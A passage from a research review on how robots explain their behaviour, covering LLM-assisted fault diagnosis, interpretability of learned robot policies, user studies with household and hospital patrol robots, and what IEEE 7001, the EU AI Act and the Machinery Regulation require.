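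One robot in the study had a steering setting at a tenth of its correct value and was missing a line of code that capped its speed command. Claude Opus 5.5 ruled out the missing cap because the robot's top speed on a straight was normal. But a later line of code also limited the speed, so its top speed would have been the same with or without the cap. When the model could query the simulator for the effects of each fault, it named both faults.

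Dan also let the models see and repair the code. On robots with two faults, 49 of Opus's repairs passed every hidden driving test, but only 17 of those removed both faults. Many of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation. A household might never notice such a fault, but an engineer would want to know about it because it can cause trouble once something else breaks.

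### Finding the faulty part

Re-solving helps once the engineer suspects the planner, but the fault may be elsewhere. Fraunhofer's *Debugging robots* reports a discussion with robotics staff who often found it frustrating to have to check the power supply, the sensors, the data transfer and whether someone had forgotten to switch a function on. Visualization tools turn a laser scanner's raw output, a large grid of numbers, into a picture of what the robot senses, but developers then have to compare that picture with the real scene or with a simulator in another window. To test a fix, they must repackage the code and load it onto the robot again.

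The Fraunhofer project drew up 14 requirements for a better tool and built a prototype that shows sensor data inside the robot's simulation. In a test with 16 people, the prototype beat two popular tools, RViz and RQT, among both experienced and inexperienced users. Experienced users still especially liked raw data in a text console, which they attributed to bad experiences with visualization tools. Their preference may therefore reflect the quality of existing tools more than a wish for maximum detail.

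People who only have to keep a robot running often don't need a diagnosis. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small humanoid robots that gave directions at a university's front desk in 2019. When the gesture software had a rare fault, a researcher or student nearby could usually reset the robot quickly. Finding and fixing the cause took several more days of debugging and reading sensor logs.

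Logs can also contain causes that nobody could see from outside. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) found that camera images are enough to diagnose a robot's failure to find an object, but that they mostly don't show why a grasp failed, even when the robot's own sensors recorded the cause.

### Language models that read the logs

Several groups now use language models to turn logs into explanations. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages over named channels. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) describes a chat tool that monitors these messages and explains errors to beginners, intermediate users or experts. In tests on a simulated robot, the tool detected all seven kinds of artificial fault, such as delayed camera images or a crashed node. ROSA, the earlier language-model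 agent it builds on, detected two, even when prompted.

The tool was much better at locating a problem than at finding its cause. Its reports identified the right topic 97% of the time and the right node 83% of the time, but the true cause only 18% of the time. That cause was usually a program the researchers had planted to corrupt the data, which is not a typical fault, and they did not treat finding it as a main measure. Three people who use ROS every day tried the tool on corrupted images and rated it 4 out of 5 on average, although in the separate scoring it never found the true cause of that fault. A good rating from an engineer can evidently mean that a tool narrowed the search, so it does not prove that the diagnosis was correct.

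Questions about how a robot's software fits together are easier. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), language models answered 97.9% of automatically generated questions correctly. Nearly all the errors concerned whether messages could pass between two parts of the system. The models got 293 of 963 answers wrong when the only connection was a background channel for settings. These mistakes could mislead an engineer looking for an unexpected connection.

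The level of detail matters even when the debugger is an AI agent. According to *ASPIRE* (2026), an agent can miss the step that failed if it has too little evidence, and too many raw images can distract it from the chain of causes. The system therefore records the inputs and outputs of each perception, planning and control step, and lets the agent look up what it needs. In one case, the agent traced a failure to a navigation target within about 20 centimetres of a table's edge.

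### Robot programmers at work

Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four engineers who program industrial robots for a German company, a kind of engineer almost absent from the motion-planning questionnaire. The four had 7 to 14 years' experience with the simulation software they use. On two days, eight weeks apart, they worked on six types of realistic task, half of them with an AI coding agent. One task was to find two syntax errors and six logic errors that their team lead had planted in a program.

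On the first day, the two engineers with the agent left nine of their 16 errors unfixed, and the two without it left five. On the second day, with one engineer absent, the two without the agent fixed every error, in 13 and 17 minutes. The one with the agent used the full 30 minutes and left all six logic errors unfixed. Yet the engineers had rated debugging as easier with the agent on the first day. Even experienced programmers can feel helped by a tool when they fix fewer errors with it.

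The engineers complained that the agent could see the code but not the real conditions in the robot's work area. It also had no access to the simulator they use to check movements by eye. On the second day, their most frequent problem was having to explain the task to the agent. The comparison included too few people to settle whether such agents help. The company's confidentiality rules also limited the comparison to an open-weight model on the company's own server, and a stronger model might have done better. But the complaint about the work area would apply to any tool that reads only code.

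*SPINE* (Ham, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a system that combines software checks with instructions for inspecting the hardware. The researchers planted faults in two remote-controlled, two-armed robots. A missing camera image, for instance, could come from a wrong device number, a loose cable or both. Robotics novices who followed the system's instructions fixed every fault on both robots, while volunteers who used a standard coding agent and their own judgement fixed 76% on one robot and 99% on the other. The paper does not describe the volunteers' expertise, so the result does not show that novices outperformed engineers.

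In single trials without the hardware instructions, the system's success on the first robot fell from 100% to 57%. A novice with a broken robot may mainly need to know which cable to check next. The system keeps a fuller record of symptoms, attempted repairs and test results, which is closer to what the experts in the questionnaire wanted.

### Learned policies with no constraints to inspect

With no list of constraints to check in a vision-language-action model, researchers try to read its internal activity instead. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number, called a feature, tracks one thing. Their method, MIND, then works as follows:

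1. Record the model's activity while the robot succeeds and fails at tasks.
2. Name a feature after a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl", if the fact is nearly always true when the feature is active.
3. Keep the name only if it also holds in new runs.
4. During a task, raise an alarm when the named features depart from their pattern in successful runs, and report the ones that contributed most.

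When a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. If the feature for "about to close" is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the model closed the gripper too soon.

MIND detects failures well, but its explanations are much weaker. On a model called π0.5, it caught 99% of simulated failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. To explain a failure, a language model turns the list of features into a short note. These notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failures of another model, OpenVLA, and for three of eight on a physical robot with a pot and a stove. Most of the notes' statements about OpenVLA matched the recorded features, so the explanations were largely faithful to the record but often missed what had gone wrong. The researchers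 attribute this to a list of concepts that covers too few stages of the task.

The names can also mislead anyone who wants to change the model. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a feature in OpenVLA to stay active, the arm usually moved in the direction that the name predicted. In π0.5, however, forcing the feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of such movements from 36% to 6%, the opposite of what an engineer relying on the name would expect. Jin and colleagues likewise found that how useful such features are for changing behaviour varies with the model and with where in the network researchers intervene.

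Some methods narrow down where a failure arises, much as logs do in a conventional robot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that the link between an instruction and the scene could still be read from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy, and concluded that the problem arose later, in producing the action. The nearest counterpart to re-solving is *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which changes the model's actual inputs and follows the effect through the rest of the run to success or failure. This can show when the robot depends on a particular input, but it does not give the engineer a safety margin to edit.

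Engineers can edit the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) estimates how individual demonstrations influence a trained robot's behavior, so that developers can choose better data and find misleading patterns in it. If the shelf robot had learned to stop whenever it saw a chair, a useful explanation would identify the demonstrations that taught it to do so, and the engineer could remove them or add others.

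The results reported for these methods concern the models and do not show that engineers repair a policy faster with them. The closest evidence on developers comes from outside robotics. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) surveyed software developers and found that they increasingly need tools that explain AI systems, and that existing tools do not meet their needs.

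## What lay users ask robots, and what they come to understand

Lay users who watch a household robot ask about more than the five topics from the motion-planning questionnaire, and few of their questions are about how the robot works. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 such questions from 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

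### Questions for household robots

Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores such as folding laundry, making tea and tidying a kitchen. They also read two reports of what an imaginary robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote two questions about what they had seen and two more that such a robot should be able to answer. They rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories, and a second person who re-sorted a sample of 96 agreed on 79% of them.

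| Subject of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |
| Assessment of its own work | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
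| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
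| Technical details | 2.7% | "How do you see the objects around you?" |

More than a third of the questions concern plain facts about what the robot did, the state of the house, or how long something took. To answer them, a robot needs a record of its actions and of what it saw. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such a record may make up a plausible answer.

Why-questions make up less than a tenth of the total, although research on explainable robots concentrates on them. Users name an alternative in only 28% of their why-questions, such as asking the owner before throwing the milk away. So only about 3% of all the questions are openly contrastive, though people may have an alternative in mind without naming it. Contrastive questions are the kind that best suits model reconciliation. Technical details come last, and even that category includes questions about whether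 the battery needs charging.

These shares depend on how people learned what the robot had done. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about the written reports but 16% of those about the videos, which already show most of the details. Someone who comes home after a robot has finished cleaning the kitchen may therefore want more facts than someone who watched it work. Half of the prompts also called for questions beyond the scene, which probably raised the number of questions about the robot's other abilities.

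The questions people asked most often differed from those they rated most important. Questions about potential problems had the highest average importance, at 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. The range is narrow, and participants were rating questions they had thought of themselves, so the lower score for why-questions doesn't mean people would be content without answers.

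Wachowiak and colleagues also compared participants by their experience with robots. Questions about execution details made up 23.3% of novices' questions and 15.7% of those from more experienced participants. Questions about the state of the environment made up 9.8% and 3.1%, respectively. The experienced group's share was 4.6 percentage points higher for questions about potential problems and 3.5 points higher for questions about how the robot made decisions.

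Hardly any engineers can have taken part, so this difference is not good evidence of the expected divide between lay users and engineers. Only 4 of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, and 21 had studied computer science, robotics or engineering. Participants rated their own experience from 1 to 7, and the 24 who chose 4 or higher were counted as "experienced". This group wrote about 450 questions, or about 19 each, so the 3.1% that concerned the environment amounts to roughly 14 questions. The paper reports no significance test for these differences. The experienced group also asked more about the robot's mental state, a category that covers its feelings as well as its beliefs, so their questions were not simply more technical. At most, the comparison suggests that some familiarity with robots shifts lay users' interest from what happened to what could go wrong.

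### When people want an explanation

The low rating for why-questions seems to contradict an earlier survey by the same group, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024). Its 186 participants watched 16 videos and indicated whether and how the robot should respond. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), show robots making errors, being unable to do something, being uncertain, behaving inefficiently, breaking social norms, meeting unforeseen circumstances and succeeding. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. Apologies, requests for help and other responses suited far fewer situations.

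The choice of videos may explain the conflict. The robots in the question dataset mostly did their chores without trouble, and the earlier participants ranked an explanation near the top in every case except ordinary success. Lay users may have little need to ask "why?" until something goes wrong.

For *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Phillips and Yanco showed 366 people a video of a robot that had to hand over a cup just out of its reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions it also shook its head. Participants agreed in all six conditions that the robot should explain itself, so the gestures were no substitute for words. They wanted a concise summary on the spot, like one a person would give, and answers to only a few follow-up questions. All the main conclusions held when the researchers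 repeated the experiment with 366 participants 15 months later.

A companion paper, *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), covers what the explanation should contain. People wanted to know why the robot had failed. Those who saw it shake its head without moving its arm also wanted to know why it had disobeyed them, while those who saw it keep moving its arm also wanted to know what it was trying to do. The researchers had meant the headshake to show that the cup was out of reach, but some people evidently took it for a refusal.

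Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, examined whether surprise makes people want an explanation. In one kitchen scenario, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. The 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and faculty from a range of disciplines. Each read at least three scenarios, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and indicated whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half of the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next.

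Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The examples in this table are invented to fit the dishwasher scenario:

| Content | How it might sound | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstance that matters | "I can't open the dishwasher with cups in my hand, so I'm opening it first." | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant action | "… Then I'll drive to the table." | 4.06 |
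| Many current beliefs | "The cups are on the table. The dishwasher is closed. My hand is empty …" | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I intend to open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them …" | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | "I'm cleaning the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| A single action | "I'm opening the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

People wanted the robot to give the circumstance that made sense of its action, and ratings fell when it added more. They did not simply want fewer words, since explanations containing only a goal or an action scored worst. But these are the opinions of academics who were reading about a robot, and nobody tested whether the preferred explanation helped them predict what the robot would do next.

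Wang and colleagues turned the result into a rule for deciding when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list, so the user doesn't hear the same explanation every day. The rule assumes that people understand and remember an explanation the first time they hear it.

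### Designing explanations with nurses

Few researchers follow users for long enough to check that assumption. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) cites a review of 96 human-robot interaction studies, only five of which had people interact with the robot more than once. The paper itself describes a longer project, in which nursing staff at a care centre in Spain helped to design a patrol robot and then worked beside it for weeks.

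*Co-designing Explainable Robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) recommends working out with users how a robot will communicate before building its autonomous behaviour. The design work took place in the centre's geriatric unit, whose patients typically stay for weeks or months. Three of the four researchers worked for PAL Robotics, the robot's manufacturer. The team spent seven days on the ward, four hours a day, steering the robot by remote control to try out deliveries, video calls, room inspections and patrols. The team and the staff chose patrols, in which the robot looks for patients who have fallen and sends an alarm to the staff's phones.

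The team then listed 37 situations that might puzzle the nursing staff. They scored each from 0 to 5 for how often it was likely to happen and for how badly people would misunderstand it, and used the average to decide what to test first. In one situation, the robot reports a fall when the person is sitting in a chair. The team planned to give the staff a short training session on what the robot can and cannot detect. Each alarm would come with the robot's picture of the scene, the reason for the alarm and a colour showing how confident the robot was. The team planned no further explanation on request because they did not expect the staff to want one.

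When the staff tried the prototype, the picture helped them decide whether to act or dismiss the alarm. They also stressed practical information unrelated to the robot's reasoning. They wanted the phone notification to include the location and the robot to wait there with its lights flashing. Different sounds for different alarms would let them know what the robot had detected without unlocking their phones.

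Managers wanted explanations after the event so that they could trace incidents, while nursing staff cared more about the robot performing well. People who work with a robot may therefore need different explanations from people who are responsible for it, even if none of them are engineers.

Gebellí and colleagues write that the project confirmed a mismatch between what engineers believe users need and what users need, but their example concerns the staff's own beliefs. The staff discovered only by trying deliveries that most patients could not reach the robot to take the items, and that it was quicker for staff to carry things themselves. These findings rest on the researchers' observations, because they gathered no user data at this stage.

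### Five weeks beside the robot

In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) later measured what the staff understood once the robot was patrolling by itself, day and night. Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants took part, and only two of them had been active in the design work. They started as lay users and became operators through a hands-on tutorial, which each shift had before the robot started work.

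The questionnaire contained six multiple-choice questions about the robot, each with five options. One was about what the robot does after it finds a closed door, and another was about how it detects one. The share of correct answers measured actual understanding. After each answer, participants rated how sure they were from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled this rating to between 0 and 1 to measure perceived understanding. They also classed a feature as learnable for a participant if that person could have found out about it from the tutorial, by working beside the robot, or by pressing an "explain me more" button in the phone app, and as unlearnable otherwise.

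Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both just before and just after the tutorial:

| | Perceived, before | Perceived, after | Actual, before | Actual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features the tutorial explained | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Features it did not explain | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The tutorial taught people about the features it covered, although they still got more than half of the questions about those features wrong. It also made them much more confident about features it had not covered, but their scores on those features did not improve significantly. A score of 0.30 is not much better than the 0.20 expected from random guessing.

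Over the next five weeks, perceived understanding rose with hours logged in to the app, with a correlation of 0.62 for learnable features and 0.30 for unlearnable ones. Actual understanding of learnable features did not rise significantly with hours, and actual understanding of unlearnable features fell as hours rose (correlation −0.40). Staff who had worked on the ward for at least a month also felt surer of their understanding than those in their first week, but the difference was not statistically significant.

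Gebellí and colleagues attribute the fall to behaviour that differs from what people intuitively expect, so they form a wrong belief that nothing corrects. For example, the robot concludes that a door is closed when it cannot find a path into the room. Someone who assumes that it looks for the door handle may work beside it for weeks without noticing their mistake. But a trolley blocking an open doorway would presumably set off the same alarm, and only someone who knew the real method would understand why.

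The correlations are only tentative evidence, because the 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, so many of the data points are not independent, and because logged-in time is only a rough measure of use. For staff who had attended the tutorial and worked beside the robot, only the two questions about how it detects standing people and closed doors could still count as unlearnable. By Zhou and Danks's reasoning, a nurse may not need to know how this detection works if she knows what to do when the alarm sounds. Her unfounded confidence is more worrying, because it gives her no reason to ask.

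Participants also reported where their knowledge came from, and many who felt fairly sure of an answer admitted they were guessing. One said "I have no idea" and then rated their understanding of the robot 4 out of 7.

### Explanations that few people requested

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* follows the same deployment to week 10, including a three-week break for repairs and holidays. By then, the staff's perceived and actual understanding were both significantly higher than before the tutorial. But they now rated their understanding significantly higher than they scored, which had not been the case at the start. This difference is weaker evidence than the separate trends, because a self-rating of 0.6 and 60% correct answers measure different things.

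Explanations might have corrected some of the wrong beliefs, but the staff seldom asked for them. They requested one after 12% of alarms about the robot's own failures, such as a blocked path, and after only 1% of alarms about patients or doors. One participant was happy to hear an explanation of a detection alarm but added, "if not, I'm not interested either." A failure alarm gave the staff a problem to fix, whereas they could dismiss a false fall alarm after glancing at the picture, which may have been all the explanation they needed.

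Participants used the button too little for the study to show how well explanations improve understanding, and there was no comparison group without the button. The explanations also came from a fixed list, whereas another of Gebellí's projects uses a language model to fit them to a profile of the user.

One participant tested the robot by lying on the floor, and lost confidence in it when it failed to notice. This person scored poorly on the questionnaire but had learned something important that none of its six questions covered. The robot gave others peace of mind, even though it missed all three real falls during the deployment because it was idle or in other rooms.

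### Online videos and long-term use

Online studies can cover far more robots and situations than a single ward. Wachowiak and colleagues used videos from seven developers, and Han, Phillips and Yanco could vary the robot's gestures while keeping everything else the same, then repeat the experiment. The ward had one type of robot, about 14 people answered each weekly questionnaire, and patients and staff from another unit moved in partway through. The research may also have changed how people behaved. One participant planned to spend a weekend shift trying things out, possibly with the next questionnaire in mind, and another used the robot "because we have to".

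A video survey cannot show whether people would bother to ask a robot questions, because the online participants had to write four for every scenario. The nursing staff had patients to look after, and pressing a button in the middle of a shift takes more effort than agreeing in a survey that a robot should explain itself. In both settings, though, people wanted explanations more when a robot failed than when it worked normally.

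A single viewing also can't show how people's questions change as they get used to a robot. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that new users may ask what a robot can do and later ask why it has departed from its normal behaviour. The ward study can't settle this either, because the button brought up two ready-made questions with their answers after each alarm, and the app had no record of what else staff would have asked.

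## What standards and laws require robots to explain, and to whom

The patrol robot's designers chose to give it a button for explanations. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, offers makers guidance on what a robot should explain and to whom. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped to write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft covers software as well as robots, and defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the recipient.

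### Five groups and their levels

The standard lists five groups that are owed information, and grades what each of them gets from 0 (nothing) to 5:

- End users learn what the robot does and why.
- The wider public and bystanders can tell that they are dealing with a machine and, one level up, find out what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers receive documents showing how the maker checked the robot. Higher levels can add a simulation, the source code and, for systems that learn, the origin and make-up of the training data.
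- Accident investigators receive recordings and logs.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses receive evidence about the company, such as its quality certificate, its assessment of ethical risks and, at level 4, complete audit trails.

The table lists the levels for end users beside those for investigators. The draft did not define the users' level 5 for robots, so that entry follows a later summary of the standard in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025).

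| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, plus high-level decisions |
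| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | Tools for visualizing the log |

Users mostly get answers from the robot, while investigators get its logs. The drafters debated whether a bare log is enough or whether people need it put in context, since an interpretation generated by the robot may contain errors. Investigators can check the robot's account against the log, but users who have only the "why" function can't.

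The investigators' levels build on one another, but the users' levels don't, so a robot can answer "why?" and still come without a manual.

Engineers are not one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues explain that designers, developers and builders apply the standard, while the five groups benefit from it. But they also point out that a naive user doesn't need to understand a robot as well as the engineer who repairs it. Leaving engineers out makes sense for the programmers who wrote the planner and can read its code, but it makes less sense if the person fixing the robot works for another company and has neither the code nor the logs.

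### A delivery robot that knocks someone over

Suppose a café's delivery robot keeps one metre away from people and 20 centimetres away from objects. A man crouches on the pavement to tie his shoe. The robot's camera software labels him as a bag, so the robot passes 20 centimetres from him and knocks him over when he stands up.

Under the standard, the man should be able to tell that a robot hit him and find out what kinds of data it records. The bystander levels that Winfield and colleagues describe do not include an answer to "why did you hit me?", because that function is for users. The café owner is the user, so at level 3 she could ask why and hear "I passed close by because I saw a bag." At level 4, she could also ask what the robot would do if a child were sitting on the kerb, which might help her decide whether to send it out again.

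An investigator could watch the recording at level 1 and match the sensor readings to the wheel movements at level 2. At level 3, the log would show that the robot decided to pass on the left, and at level 4, that it did so because it had detected a bag and was leaving enough room.

None of this shows why the software classified a crouching man as a bag. An engineer would want to know the software's confidence score for the label and whether its training images included people crouching. The closest provision in the standard gives certifiers information on the training data.

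The people who specify the café's robot decide how much of this it must provide, ideally after assessing the ethical risks. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, the maker of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner chooses only levels 1 and 2 for users, because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds, but level 3 for investigators. A robot that drives among pedestrians would presumably need more. However, a robot formally complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a robot "compliant" without giving its level for each group.

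### Having an explanation and understanding it

To award a level, an assessor checks whether the required feature is demonstrably there. This can establish who is owed information and whether the maker has provided a way to get it, but finding out whether the café owner understands the robot's answer requires a test with people. The nursing staff in Spain had a tutorial and an explanation button, which together come close to levels 1 and 3, but they still misunderstood much about their robot. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people overconfident in a system.

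Winikoff and colleagues find the standard's coverage of explanations too limited and offer a more detailed scoresheet. Besides "why?" and "what if?", it covers questions such as "why not?" and "what would have to change?". It also has entries for how reliable the explanations are and what the maker has done to ensure this, because an invented explanation could be worse than none. The safest source is the software module that made the decision, or a log of what went into that module's decision. If a separate model produces the explanations, the maker should check in test scenarios that varying the stated reasons changes the behaviour, much as in Foutter and colleagues' strict test of faithfulness. But the scoresheet has no entry for whether anyone understood the explanation.

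### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. Three of its articles bear on explanations:

| Article | Who owes it | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output that the deployer can interpret, and instructions covering accuracy, limits, known risks and, where relevant, how to read the logs |
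| 14 | Provider | The person overseeing the system | A design that lets this person understand its limits, notice faults, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | A person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Under Article 13, providers must describe any features that help explain the output, but they don't have to include a "why?" button. Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives individuals a right to an explanation, and it will apply to few robots. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on a listed type of system, such as one that evaluates workers. A warehouse worker dismissed based on such a system's output could demand an explanation, but the man on the pavement could not, because the café made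 no decision about him.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and changed how they apply to robots. Most robots built for work are legally machinery. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 no longer bind makers directly, even if the robot's AI is high-risk because it serves as a safety component. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). These must reflect the section of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, as well as four other articles, which do not include Article 86.

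The amendment also redefined "safety component" to cover parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and parts whose failure would endanger them. The café robot's person detector would clearly qualify, but software that only picks the quickest route probably would not.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing a directive from 2006 |
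| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in products that remain directly under the Act, such as toys |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

The first of these dates appears in a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly, which is interested because the Machinery Regulation also applies there. So as of December 2026, neither the Act's high-risk rules nor the Machinery Regulation's provisions on autonomous machines bind the maker of a new robot.

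### Instructions and logs under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring robots to explain themselves. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This provision presumably excludes robots that follow only hand-written rules, but it is less clear whether it covers a robot whose network stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The duty covers only planned actions, so the robot doesn't have to explain a failure afterwards, when lay users most want an explanation.

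The rules on instructions differ by audience. Every machine needs instructions, including its intended use, foreseeable misuse, remaining risks, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. If non-professionals will operate it, the wording and layout must suit the level of general education that the manufacturer can reasonably expect of them. Maintenance instructions for the manufacturer's own specialists may be in a single EU language that those specialists understand. The information needed to control the machine must not overload the operator.

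Technicians get more from this law than from IEEE 7001. It requires automated machinery to have a connection for diagnostic equipment, and every machine to be able to identify the software it needs to run safely. These features help technicians find an explanation, though they don't provide one.

The rules on logs are stricter about recording than about access. A self-evolving machine must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, to be kept for a year. This resembles level 4 for investigators in IEEE 7001, which Winfield and colleagues considered beyond what a robot's software interface would normally expose. A separate log, kept for five years, tracks interventions and new versions of the safety software. But both logs are only for showing a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements.

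This means an official could see why the café's robot treated the man as a bag, if its software counts as self-evolving. The man, his lawyer and the café owner would have to rely on other laws or on the maker's goodwill.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a similar accident with a forklift. Its AI fails to recognize the driver's colleague, who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake never engages. The driver gets no explanation, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the amendment leaves such safeguards uncertain until August 2028.

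The delay may matter less than they suggest, since the high-risk rules for AI in other products start on the same date. The record is a more lasting problem, because from January 2027 a new forklift with self-evolving safety software would have to keep one, but the regulation gives the driver no right to see it. The Commission could help by carrying over into its new requirements the Article 13 duty to tell deployers how to read the logs, so that the employer could at least interpret them.

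Many robots fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes self-driving cars, machines built for the military or police, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU law on electrical safety or radio equipment, which may well include the robot that couldn't put the mug on the shelf. Radio equipment remains directly under the AI Act, so if that robot had Wi-Fi and high-risk AI, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to its maker from August 2028. The household would then have instructions and a way to stop the robot, but the law might still not require the robot to mention the chair.

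### Operators and inspectors in a nuclear store

Nuclear sites have their own regulators, and the Machinery Regulation exempts machines for nuclear installations if complying could undermine nuclear safety. A report published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation calls the opacity of machine learning a significant challenge, because it makes a system's actions hard to interpret and its malfunctions hard to explain.

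*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that would let a robot answer questions from both its users and its inspectors. Machine learning handles only narrow jobs such as recognizing objects. A program that works with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the larger decisions, and all of the robot's information passes through this program or is copied to it. A second program, the explainer, stores the information it needs to answer questions.

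Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures radiation at fixed points. An operator asks why it went to point C instead of point B. The explainer looks up the stored beliefs and answers that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could add a picture so the operator can check whether the obstacle is real.

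An inspector wants to know whether the rover would break a safety rule, and asks why it can't go to point X, which is too close to a waste drum. Nothing has happened yet, so there is no record to look up. Instead, the explainer does a dry run:

1. It passes the instruction "go to X" to the decision program.
2. The program looks for a plan that would carry out the instruction and finds that a rule blocks it.
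3. The explainer reports the rule and the belief behind it, which is that the map shows X closer to a drum than the rover may go.

This would help a certifier, who could test many forbidden instructions in simulation before the rover enters the store. But it shows only that the rover will not take actions that break the rule according to its own information. If the map puts the drum in the wrong place, the rover can pass the simulation and still drive too close. Similarly, the café's robot mistook a man for a bag and kept the right distance for a bag.

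The paper proposes a design that Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built. They argue that developers should ask everyone who will depend on the explanations, including regulators, what they need. Taylor had already led a study that did this, *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022). The researchers presented scenarios to 16 people with a stake in the nuclear sector, asked what they would want to know, and compared the results with the way people explain things. In the architecture paper, Luckcuck and colleagues describe this method in a sentence but don't report any of the answers or how many of the 16 were operators, engineers or inspectors. They took their own focus on past actions and blocked future ones from earlier literature, and they accept that the people who work with a particular robot may need other kinds of explanation too.

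## Experiments that give technical and lay audiences the same explanations

A few experiments have given the same explanations to people with and without a technical background. They test the supposed divide between engineers and lay users more directly than studies like the nuclear researchers', which asked people what they wanted explained and so could not show whether one explanation could serve everybody. But the technical participants were mostly crowd workers and students, and most of the experiments measured opinions of the explanations, not understanding.

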